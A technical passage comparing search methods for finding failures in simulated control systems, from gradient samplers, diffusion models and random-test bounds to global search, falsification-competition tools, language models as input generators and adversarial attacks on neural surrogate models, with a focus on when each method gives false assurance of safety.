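The bound is an upper limit, so a sampler may need far fewer steps in practice. The bound also assumes that the cost is smooth. Dawson and Fan acknowledge that this assumption is hard to check and is false for rigid contact. Even when every condition holds, a sampler with ε = 0.01 may completely miss a set of failures with a probability of 0.5% under the target.

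The theorem also gives no faster way to find the true worst case. Ma and colleagues prove that, for some functions of this kind, any optimiser that works by querying points needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with d to get close to the minimum. Their construction hides the minimum in one of exponentially many small balls. Sampling is faster in their paper because it is a different problem, in which a sampler with a fixed β can converge without finding that ball, since the ball has hardly any probability. Finding the minimum reliably would require β to grow roughly in proportion to d, and their bound on the number of sampling steps would then be exponential too.

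### Gradients through rendered images

Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, extend the method to robots that steer by camera. The gradient for such a robot depends on how each image is rendered as well as on the physics, so they wrote a differentiable simulator and renderer. They tested the method on driving, drone flight and grasping, along with the three tasks from 2023.

However severe a failure is, their target distribution gives it at most e (about 2.7) times the weight of a disturbance exactly on the threshold with the same prior probability. The sampler therefore concentrates on likely failures, with no strong push towards the true worst case.

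The RADIUM study compared versions of RADIUM with and without gradients against domain randomisation, alternating gradient descent and Learning to Collide, an adversarial search that does not use the simulator's gradients. It tested each repaired design on 1,000 random disturbances. On the tasks without cameras, the gradient-based methods had lower failure rates and costs than the gradient-free ones, and the gradient-based version of RADIUM did best.

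With cameras, alternating gradient descent no longer had lower failure rates than Learning to Collide. Dawson and colleagues suggest that the renderer's gradients may be poor, because the image changes abruptly when one object hides another. Both versions of RADIUM still achieved low failure rates, and the gradient-based one did better on some tasks. The researchers credit the accept-or-reject step, which can discard a large jump caused by a bad gradient. If the gradient is zero, the algorithm becomes a random walk, so it can keep exploring where gradient descent would stop.

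In this comparison, each method ran the same number of simulations but did not use the same computing time. Calculating gradients increased the time per simulation from 0.39 to 1.77 seconds for the drone among fixed obstacles, and from 2.2 to 6.7 seconds for the car at an intersection. With equal computing time, the gradient-free version could have run about four times as many drone simulations, which might have reduced the difference.

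They also tested the driving controller on a one-tenth-scale car, with 20 random disturbances for each version of the controller.

| Controller | Failures in simulation | Failures on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.4% of 1,000 | 5 of 20 |
| Repaired | 0.6% of 1,000 | 1 of 20 |

Dawson and colleagues describe this as a fivefold improvement in safety. The simulated results clearly show an improvement, but the hardware sample is small. If the two controllers were equally reliable and six of the 40 runs failed, there would be about a 9% chance that the repaired controller had at most one of those failures.

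The difference between the two columns is more certain. If the original controller's true failure rate on the car were 4.4%, the chance of five or more failures in 20 runs would be about 0.15%. The real car probably fails more often than the simulator predicts, and no search inside the simulator could have revealed that.

### Newer samplers and the failures they miss

Several later methods generate disturbances that cause failures by training a diffusion model, which turns random noise into samples through a series of small corrections. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024), more than 66% of the generated disturbances caused failures, even in lunar lander and F-16 simulations where failures are rare. Adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to find failures, also had a high success rate on the lander, but it did so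 by learning to produce a single most likely failure. The share of samples that fail is therefore a poor measure of how many kinds of failure a method can find.

A better test compares the generated failures with those from a very large number of random simulations. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) does this for a car at an intersection, using both a diffusion model and the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a simple distribution to the worst samples found so far. In one scenario, the cross-entropy method produced too few failures of two kinds and too many of a third, rare kind. The diffusion model matched the random simulations more closely, with a density score of 0.89 compared with 0.64. This score rises when samples lie close to known failures, so a method can score highly and still miss some kinds of failure entirely.

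Diffusion models can miss whole groups of failures too. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) considers an intersection where another vehicle can arrive from different roads. A single model trained on unbalanced data missed failures involving vehicles from some of the roads, so the researchers trained a separate model for each scenario. This was possible because they already knew the scenarios, but an engineer has no reason to train a model for a kind of failure they don't know exists.

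A diverse sample can also mislead engineers who use it to estimate how often a system fails. Importance sampling draws more disturbances from dangerous regions and gives each one a smaller weight to compensate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that standard inequalities can provide guarantees for such weighted estimates with a finite number of samples. But suppose a system fails in extreme wind from the left or the right, each with a probability of one in a million. A sampler that only draws wind from the right will put the total at one in a million, half the true figure, and drawing more samples the same way would narrow the uncertainty around that wrong estimate without correcting it.

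The theory behind these samplers has the same limitation as the earlier choice of β. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) proves that a distribution with exponential weights concentrates entirely on failures as β grows without limit, provided that the score separates failing inputs from safe ones. This result is about the target distribution and does not show that a sampler can reach every failure. Raising β also makes the ridges between failures harder to cross.

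Variety matters for repair as well. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) trains a driving controller against a changing distribution of hostile scenarios, to avoid overfitting to a narrow set of hard but unrealistic cases. Dawson and Fan had found that domain randomisation sometimes gave designs with a lower average cost than theirs, and suggested combining predicted failures with ordinary random cases during repair. *SPHINX* (2026) similarly adds scenarios based on diagnosed failures to the controller's original training data.

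*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that the choice of search algorithm may affect which failures a tester finds. It also notes that a reliable driving system rarely collides in plain random simulation.

### What independent random tests add

Random tests are inefficient at finding rare failures, but they do not depend on gradients, basins or a trained model. Dawson and Fan discovered the two misleading repairs in the 2023 study only because they ran random tests.

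The earlier formula for the chance of N clean runs, (1 − p)^N, also gives an upper limit on the failure probability p. Setting it to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A tester who sees no failures in N runs can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below about 3/N. With 100,000 clean runs, the limit is 0.003%.

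The running time depends on the simulator. Based on the times reported for *RADIUM*, 100,000 runs one after another would take about 18 minutes for the 57-node power grid and 17 hours for ten drones.

After an engineer uses a failed test case to change the design, the rule applies to the next version only if it is tested on new cases, because the design may now be fitted to the old ones. Even with new tests for every version, repeated attempts make it more likely that a faulty design will pass. A design that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 299 tests, but if an engineer tries 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Dividing the permitted 5% error among the 20 versions corrects for this, and raises the limit from about 3/N to about 6/N.

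Even a limit this low does not bound the worst case. In the power-grid task, each transmission line has a 5% probability of being down, independently of the others. A failure that occurs only when four particular lines are down together has a probability of 0.05⁴, or about 6 in a million. There is a 54% chance that all 100,000 random tests would miss it, but an attacker who can choose which lines to cut could cause it at will. The calculation also depends on the lines failing independently, and a storm can bring down several neighbouring lines at once.

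## Benchmark comparisons of local, global and combined search

Random tests choose each φ without using earlier results. Simulated annealing, evolutionary search and Bayesian optimisation also need only the margin from each simulation, but they use earlier margins to decide what to test next. They can accept a worse point or jump to a distant one, so they can move on from points where a gradient search gets stuck. In benchmarks they also miss failures, including some that a gradient search finds.

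### How global searches choose the next test

The earlier braking example can be extended to two parameters. The margin is now the distance in metres between the car and the obstacle once the car has stopped. The searcher varies the share of the sensor signal that is lost, φ₁, and the wetness of the road, φ₂, each between 0 and 1. The car slows down as the signal weakens, which adds to the margin, but from φ₁ = 0.7 onwards it brakes late and loses four metres:

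m(φ) = 5 + 2φ₁ − 3φ₂, for φ₁ below 0.7

m(φ) = 1 + 2φ₁ − 3φ₂, for φ₁ from 0.7 to 1

The true worst-case margin is −0.6 at (0.7, 1), and failures fill 3% of the allowed set. A gradient search that starts with φ₁ below 0.7 follows the slope away from the failures and stops at (0, 1), where the margin is 2.

Simulated annealing keeps a single current point and proposes a random point nearby. If the margin there is lower, it moves. If the margin is higher by Δ, it moves with probability

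e^(−Δ/T)

The temperature T starts high, so the search moves freely, and then falls. The Langevin sampler has a similar accept-or-reject rule but uses the gradient to make its proposals. The table shows a short annealing run that starts where the gradient search stopped, with T = 1 and proposals that change each parameter by up to 0.3.

| Test | Proposed φ | Margin | Chance of moving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
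| 1 | (0.3, 0.9) | 2.9 | 41% | Moves |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.6) | 3.6 | 50% | Stays at (0.3, 0.9) |
| 3 | (0.5, 1.0) | 3.0 | 90% | Moves |
| 4 | (0.75, 0.95) | −0.35 | 100% | Counterexample |

The search left the local minimum because it accepted two worse points. Another run could take much longer. With T = 0.1, the chance of accepting the first move would have been about 1 in 8,100, so a search that cools too early gets stuck much as gradient descent does.

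Evolutionary search keeps a population of points. In differential evolution, a common version, each new candidate starts from the best point so far and adds a scaled difference between two other members, a and b:

candidate = best + F·(a − b)

The candidate replaces an existing member if its margin is lower. In the braking example, let the best point be (0, 1), with a = (0.9, 0.2), b = (0.1, 0.3) and F = 0.9. The candidate is (0.72, 0.91), which has a margin of −0.29, so the search reaches the failure in one jump. As the population gathers in one dip, the differences between its members shrink and so do the jumps. If every member is in the wrong dip by then, the search will probably stay there.

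Bayesian optimisation keeps every test and fits a statistical model to them, usually a Gaussian process. For any untested φ, the model gives a predicted margin and a measure of its own uncertainty. One common rule is to test the point with the lowest value of

predicted margin − κ × uncertainty

where κ controls how much the search explores. Suppose the model predicts a margin of 2.0 near (0, 1), with an uncertainty of 0.1, and 3.5 in an untested corner, with an uncertainty of 2. With κ = 2, the values are 1.8 and −0.5, so the next test is in the corner. The search leaves a local minimum because repeated tests there reduce the uncertainty, while distant regions stay uncertain. But the model usually assumes that nearby points have similar margins. Where the margin jumps, as it does at φ₁ = 0.7, the model can be confident and wrong.

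### Combining global and local search

In *Combined Global and Local Search for the Falsification of Hybrid Systems*, Kuřátko and Ratschan (2014) alternate between global search, which is good at reaching new regions, and gradient descent, which is good at finding the lowest point within a region. A hybrid system moves smoothly within one mode until a condition switches it to another, as when a car changes gear. The number of possible mode sequences grows exponentially with their length, so a gradient search is unlikely to start in a sequence that leads to a failure.

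Their method collects short simulated segments, which do not have to join up. It gives each chain of segments a cost, made up of its distance from the allowed initial states, the gaps between its segments and its distance from the unsafe states. A chain with zero cost is a real failure. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Find the cheapest chain, using a standard shortest-path algorithm.
2. Use gradients to adjust the starting point and duration of each segment, so that the gaps close.
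3. If this does not produce a failure, add new states, simulate forwards and backwards from them, and return to step 1.

Step 2 can fail because of a local minimum, or because a path only grazes the boundary where the mode switches, which leaves the gradient undefined. In either case the algorithm goes back to exploring. In practice it accepts a chain whose gaps add up to less than a small threshold, so an engineer should confirm the system's failure with one unbroken simulation.

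Kuřátko and Ratschan tested the method on a standard navigation problem with 16 modes, running each version 100 times. They compared it with two versions that simulate whole paths of a fixed length and then apply gradient descent.

| Version | Runs that found a failure | Average simulated time in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Joined segments, any length | 99 | 1,937 |
| Whole paths, length 10 | 85 | 1,260 |
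| Whole paths, length 20 | 89 | 2,935 |

A combined search can miss a failure. The best of the three versions missed it in one run, and the others missed it in 11 and 15 runs. All three versions mix global and local search, so the results don't show how either would perform alone.

*Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (Yaghoubi and Fainekos, 2018) compares searches with and without gradient descent on a simulated steam condenser with a neural-network controller. Each search varies the steam flow between 3.99 and 4.01 for 35 seconds, and the system fails if the pressure leaves the range 87 to 87.5 during the last five seconds. The combined searches switch from random sampling to gradient descent after 50 samples without improvement, or from simulated annealing to gradient descent after 30 steps without improvement.

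| Search | Runs that found a failure | Average simulations | Average lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 0 of 50 | 600 | 0.0843 |
| Simulated annealing | 0 of 50 | 600 | 0.0503 |
| Random with gradient descent | 50 of 50 | 87 | −0.0018 |
| Annealing with gradient descent | 50 of 50 | 62 | −0.0016 |

Gradient descent alone also failed to find a violation. Starting from three constant flows, it lowered the margin from around 0.2 to about 0.0003, but never below zero. An engineer who used only one of these methods would have concluded that the condenser was safe.

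The random runs totalled 30,000 simulations without a failure. By the earlier rule of thumb, 3/N, this puts the probability of failure under that sampling below 0.01%, yet the combined searches found a failure every time. The failure is very shallow, which favours methods that can make fine adjustments. Gradient descent may also owe some of its advantage to a wider choice of signals, because it could reshape the whole flow signal, whereas samplers usually vary only a few control points.

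### The 2025 falsification competition

ARCH-COMP is an annual competition for tools that test or verify systems with continuous and switching behaviour. Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*, describe the falsification category. Teams run their tools on their own machines and submit the inputs that caused failures, and the organisers check that each one breaks the requirement. The tools choose their tests in very different ways:

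| Tool | Method |
|---|---|
| ARIsTEO | Searches a fast approximate model, then corrects it with real simulations |
| ATheNA | Simulated annealing on a mixture of the margin and a hand-written score |
| FalCAuN | Learns a finite-state model and checks it for violations |
| FlexiFal | Searches a decision tree fitted to earlier simulations |
| ForeSee | Tree search over parts of the requirement, followed by numerical optimisation |
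| FReaK | Fits a linear model and uses a mixed-integer solver to find its worst path |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | Bayesian optimisation over all of a system's requirements together |

The competition shows how much these tools improve on blind sampling. It cannot show whether global search is better than gradient search, because none of the published descriptions mentions following gradients through the original simulator.

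*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) compiles results for 21 requirements. Each tool had ten runs per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per run. For every requirement, at least one tool found a failure in all ten runs. FReaK had the best result on 20 requirements and ARIsTEO on the other. Uniform random sampling found a failure in all ten runs for 12 requirements, in some runs for three, and in none for six.

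One of those six requires a car to stay at or below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds. The searcher sets seven throttle values and three brake values, spread over 50 seconds. Full throttle with no braking gives a peak speed of 120.2, only 0.2 too fast, so the failures lie in a small corner of the allowed inputs. The speed in the first 20 seconds depends mainly on six of the ten values. If each of those six had to be within 5% of its limit, a random test would have a 1 in 64 million chance of finding a failure.

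FReaK needed 4.8 simulations on average. A gradient search might also have done well. More throttle generally means more speed, so the slope should lead to the right corner from most starting points. Local search can easily find some failures that are hard to find by random sampling.

The steam condenser was also in the competition, with the same requirement and range of flows. Random sampling never found a failure, but FReaK found one in every run, after an average of 45 simulations. The two combined searches of Yaghoubi and Fainekos needed 62 and 87 simulations, so gradients through the simulator were reasonably competitive with the best tool of 2025. This is only a rough comparison, because the two studies set up their searches differently.

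The results also depend on what the teams already knew. ATheNA's team reverse-engineered each model to write the tool's scores. For one requirement about first gear, the tool did not use the margin at all and searched for inputs whose first three throttle settings were close to 35%, 0% and 50%. Success on a familiar benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a tool would find an unknown failure in a new system. Results are also hard to compare across years because the entrants change. FReaK did not take part in 2026, while CRLFal, a reinforcement-learning tool, joined (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, 2026).

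### Language models as falsifiers

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used the same benchmarks to test whether a language model could choose the inputs. They gave the model the requirement, the names and limits of the inputs, and the results of the last ten tests, including the moment that determined the margin. The model proposed one new input at a time. They stopped each run after 100 simulations to save money.

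The model, gpt-5-mini, ranked first on 14 of the 21 requirements, including two ties. On six requirements, its first input caused a failure in all ten runs. The table shows some of its best and worst results. Each entry gives the number of successful runs out of ten, with the average number of simulations in those successful runs in brackets.

| Requirement | Best 2025 tool | Uniform random | Language model |
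|---|---|---|---|
| Car stays within speed limit | 10 (4.8) | 0 | 10 (1.0) |
| Aircraft avoids the ground | 10 (1.0) | 0 | 10 (1.0) |
| Car stays in first gear for a minimum time | 10 (8.7) | 1 (923) | 0 |
| Levitating magnet settles in position | 10 (2.0) | 10 (38.6) | 1 (97.0) |
| Steam pressure stays in range | 10 (45.1) | 0 | 0 |

The model's main advantage seems to be its ability to use the meaning of variable names. When the prompt contained only numbers, a smaller model needed 25.2 simulations on average to find the speed-limit failure, and missed it in one run in ten. When the prompt gave the requirement and named the throttle, brake and speed, the average fell to 1.4 and every run succeeded. In another model's reasoning trace, the plan was simply to use full throttle and no brake.

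Including names in the prompt did not always help. On one requirement for a line of cars, the smaller model succeeded in all ten runs when given only numbers, but in only five when the prompt also included the names and the requirement. On a different requirement for the magnet, it found the failure at the first attempt in every run even without names, while random sampling never did. This may be because language models tend to propose regular inputs, such as a constant signal, which random sampling almost never produces. The benchmarks have also been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training.

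The magnet result in the table is a clear case of false assurance. Random sampling takes 38.6 simulations on average to find the failure, so it would succeed within 100 simulations about 92% of the time. The language model succeeded within 100 simulations in one run out of ten. Its guesses can evidently keep the search away from failures that random sampling would soon find. The first-gear result is weaker evidence, because random sampling needed far more than 100 simulations there.

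For the car benchmarks, each round with the stronger model took about 82 seconds on average, so saving a few simulations is worthwhile only if each simulation is slow or expensive.

### Differential evolution against PGD

Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) compare global and gradient search more directly in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*. They trained four neural networks to predict the pressure and flow in a heat exchanger similar to designs for advanced nuclear reactors. Such surrogate models replace a slow physical simulation with a prediction that takes milliseconds. Each network has 102 inputs: the coolant's speed and temperature at the inlet, and the heat reaching the wall at 100 points.

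An attacker could replace one, three, five or ten inputs with values within one standard deviation of their training averages. The attack succeeded if the prediction changed by more than 30%, so the margin is 0.3 minus the relative change. This measure of harm from a false sensor reading can include changes that are not model errors, because even a perfect model would respond to a false coolant speed. The comparison between the two searches still holds because both had the same target.

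| Network | Inputs changed | Differential evolution | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| POD-DeepONet | 1 to 10 | 34% | 0–6% |
| S-DeepONet | 3 to 10 | 94–100% | 6–44% |
| MIMONet | 10 | 36% | 36% |
| NOMAD | 10 | 66% | 82% |

Roy and colleagues attribute the differences to gradient quality. POD-DeepONet builds its predictions from 32 fixed patterns for each output, which they argue interferes with gradient search. They describe NOMAD's gradients as well-conditioned, and on that network PGD overtook differential evolution when both could change ten inputs.

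PGD failed on POD-DeepONet, while even random sampling, with 50 attempts per case, succeeded in 0.6% to 8.7% of cases. However, bad gradients may not be the reason. Roy and colleagues found that almost all of this network's sensitivity is to a single input, and differential evolution did as well with one change as with ten. Searching along one input should be easy, since 21 evenly spaced tests would cover its range in steps of 0.1.

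PGD's settings may also help explain the gap. Each run took 100 steps of size 0.01, on a scale where the permitted range runs from −1 to 1. If each step moved an input by 0.01, a run starting at 0.4 could reach only −0.6 and would miss a failure at −1. The change in the prediction also grows in both directions from the original input, so the search can move towards the wrong limit. Roy and colleagues restarted PGD from random points, which should reduce both problems, so the settings may explain only part of the gap. Differential evolution could also make far more attempts than a single PGD run. When changing one input, it could test up to 40 candidates in each of 150 generations, or about 6,000 predictions. It then ran up to 50 steps of a local optimiser, so it was also a combined search.

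The exact size of the gap is uncertain too. In the main results, which cover 310 test cases, differential evolution succeeded on POD-DeepONet in only 24.5% to 29.6% of cases at the same threshold. Its advantage over PGD is large with either set of figures.

The NOMAD result is the most relevant to false assurance from global search. If both searches ran on the same cases, PGD found failures that differential evolution missed in at least 16% of them. An engineer who had switched to global search, believing it could not get stuck, would have passed those cases as safe.

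### Why global search does not cure false assurance

To change ten inputs, differential evolution searches over ten positions and ten values, or 20 numbers in all. A grid with ten values for each number would have 10²⁰ cases. At two milliseconds per prediction, which is about the speed of these networks, testing every case would take six billion years. Differential evolution made at most about 60,000 predictions per attack.

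A much coarser grid is also too large to test in full. Splitting each of 20 ranges in half gives 2²⁰ regions, or about a million, and the competition's budget of 1,500 simulations could put a test in at most 0.14% of them. However a search chooses its tests, it has no direct evidence about the other regions, and the margins it has already measured are a useful guide only if the margins there follow a similar pattern. Kornowski and colleagues proved a worst-case version of this limit for every search that learns only by querying points.

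Many real problems are easier than these counts suggest, because only a few parameters matter. Differential evolution succeeded on every S-DeepONet case in the main results when it could change ten inputs, and that network is sensitive mainly to four or five directions. But an engineer usually does not know in advance which parameters matter, or whether a failure depends on an unusual combination of the others.

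Even a complete grid leaves gaps between its points. Closing them requires a limit on how fast the margin can change. Suppose each of the 20 parameters ranges from 0 to 1, and the grid points are at the centres of equal cells. No φ is then further than

0.05 × √20 ≈ 0.22

from a grid point. If the margin changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, and every grid point has a margin above 0.22, the whole set is safe. This would be a real proof, but it needs all 10²⁰ tests, and no such limit exists for a simulator whose margin jumps.

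Convergence theorems do not provide the missing assurance either. Kuřátko and Ratschan prove that their algorithm finds a failure with probability 1 if one exists, given exact simulations and a local search that succeeds from any chain with a low enough cost. The theorem does not bound how long this takes, so it gives no assurance about a search stopped after a finite time.

Simulated annealing has a similar guarantee. On a finite set of test points, the probability that it is at the lowest point approaches 1 if the temperature at step k falls no faster than d/ln k, where d is the depth of the deepest local minimum that isn't global. With d = 1, cooling to a temperature of 0.05 at that rate takes e²⁰ steps, or about 485 million. Practical searches cool much faster, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

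### Choosing a search

Gradient search is the better choice when the simulator provides accurate gradients and the margin varies smoothly, especially if many parameters matter at once, since a global search would have to infer each slope from separate tests. Gradients also help find shallow failures like the condenser's, where a search has to adjust an input very precisely.

Global search is better where the margin has jumps or flat stretches, as with gear changes, or where the simulator gives no gradients. It works best with few parameters. Bayesian optimisation suits slow simulations, because it uses a lot of computation to choose each test. Evolutionary search can run a whole population in parallel and handle discrete choices, such as which sensors to tamper with. Annealing is simple to set up, but it usually needs many tests and runs them one at a time, so it suits fast simulators.

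If gradients are available but the margin may have several local minima, the condenser results support combining global search with gradient descent, switching to gradient descent whenever the global search stops improving. When the inputs have meaningful names, a language model could supply some starting points, and Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues suggest following these with numerical optimisation. Some of the budget should still go to random tests because the language model did so badly on the magnet.

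For a small ReLU network, an engineer can also run an exact solver once these searches have found nothing.
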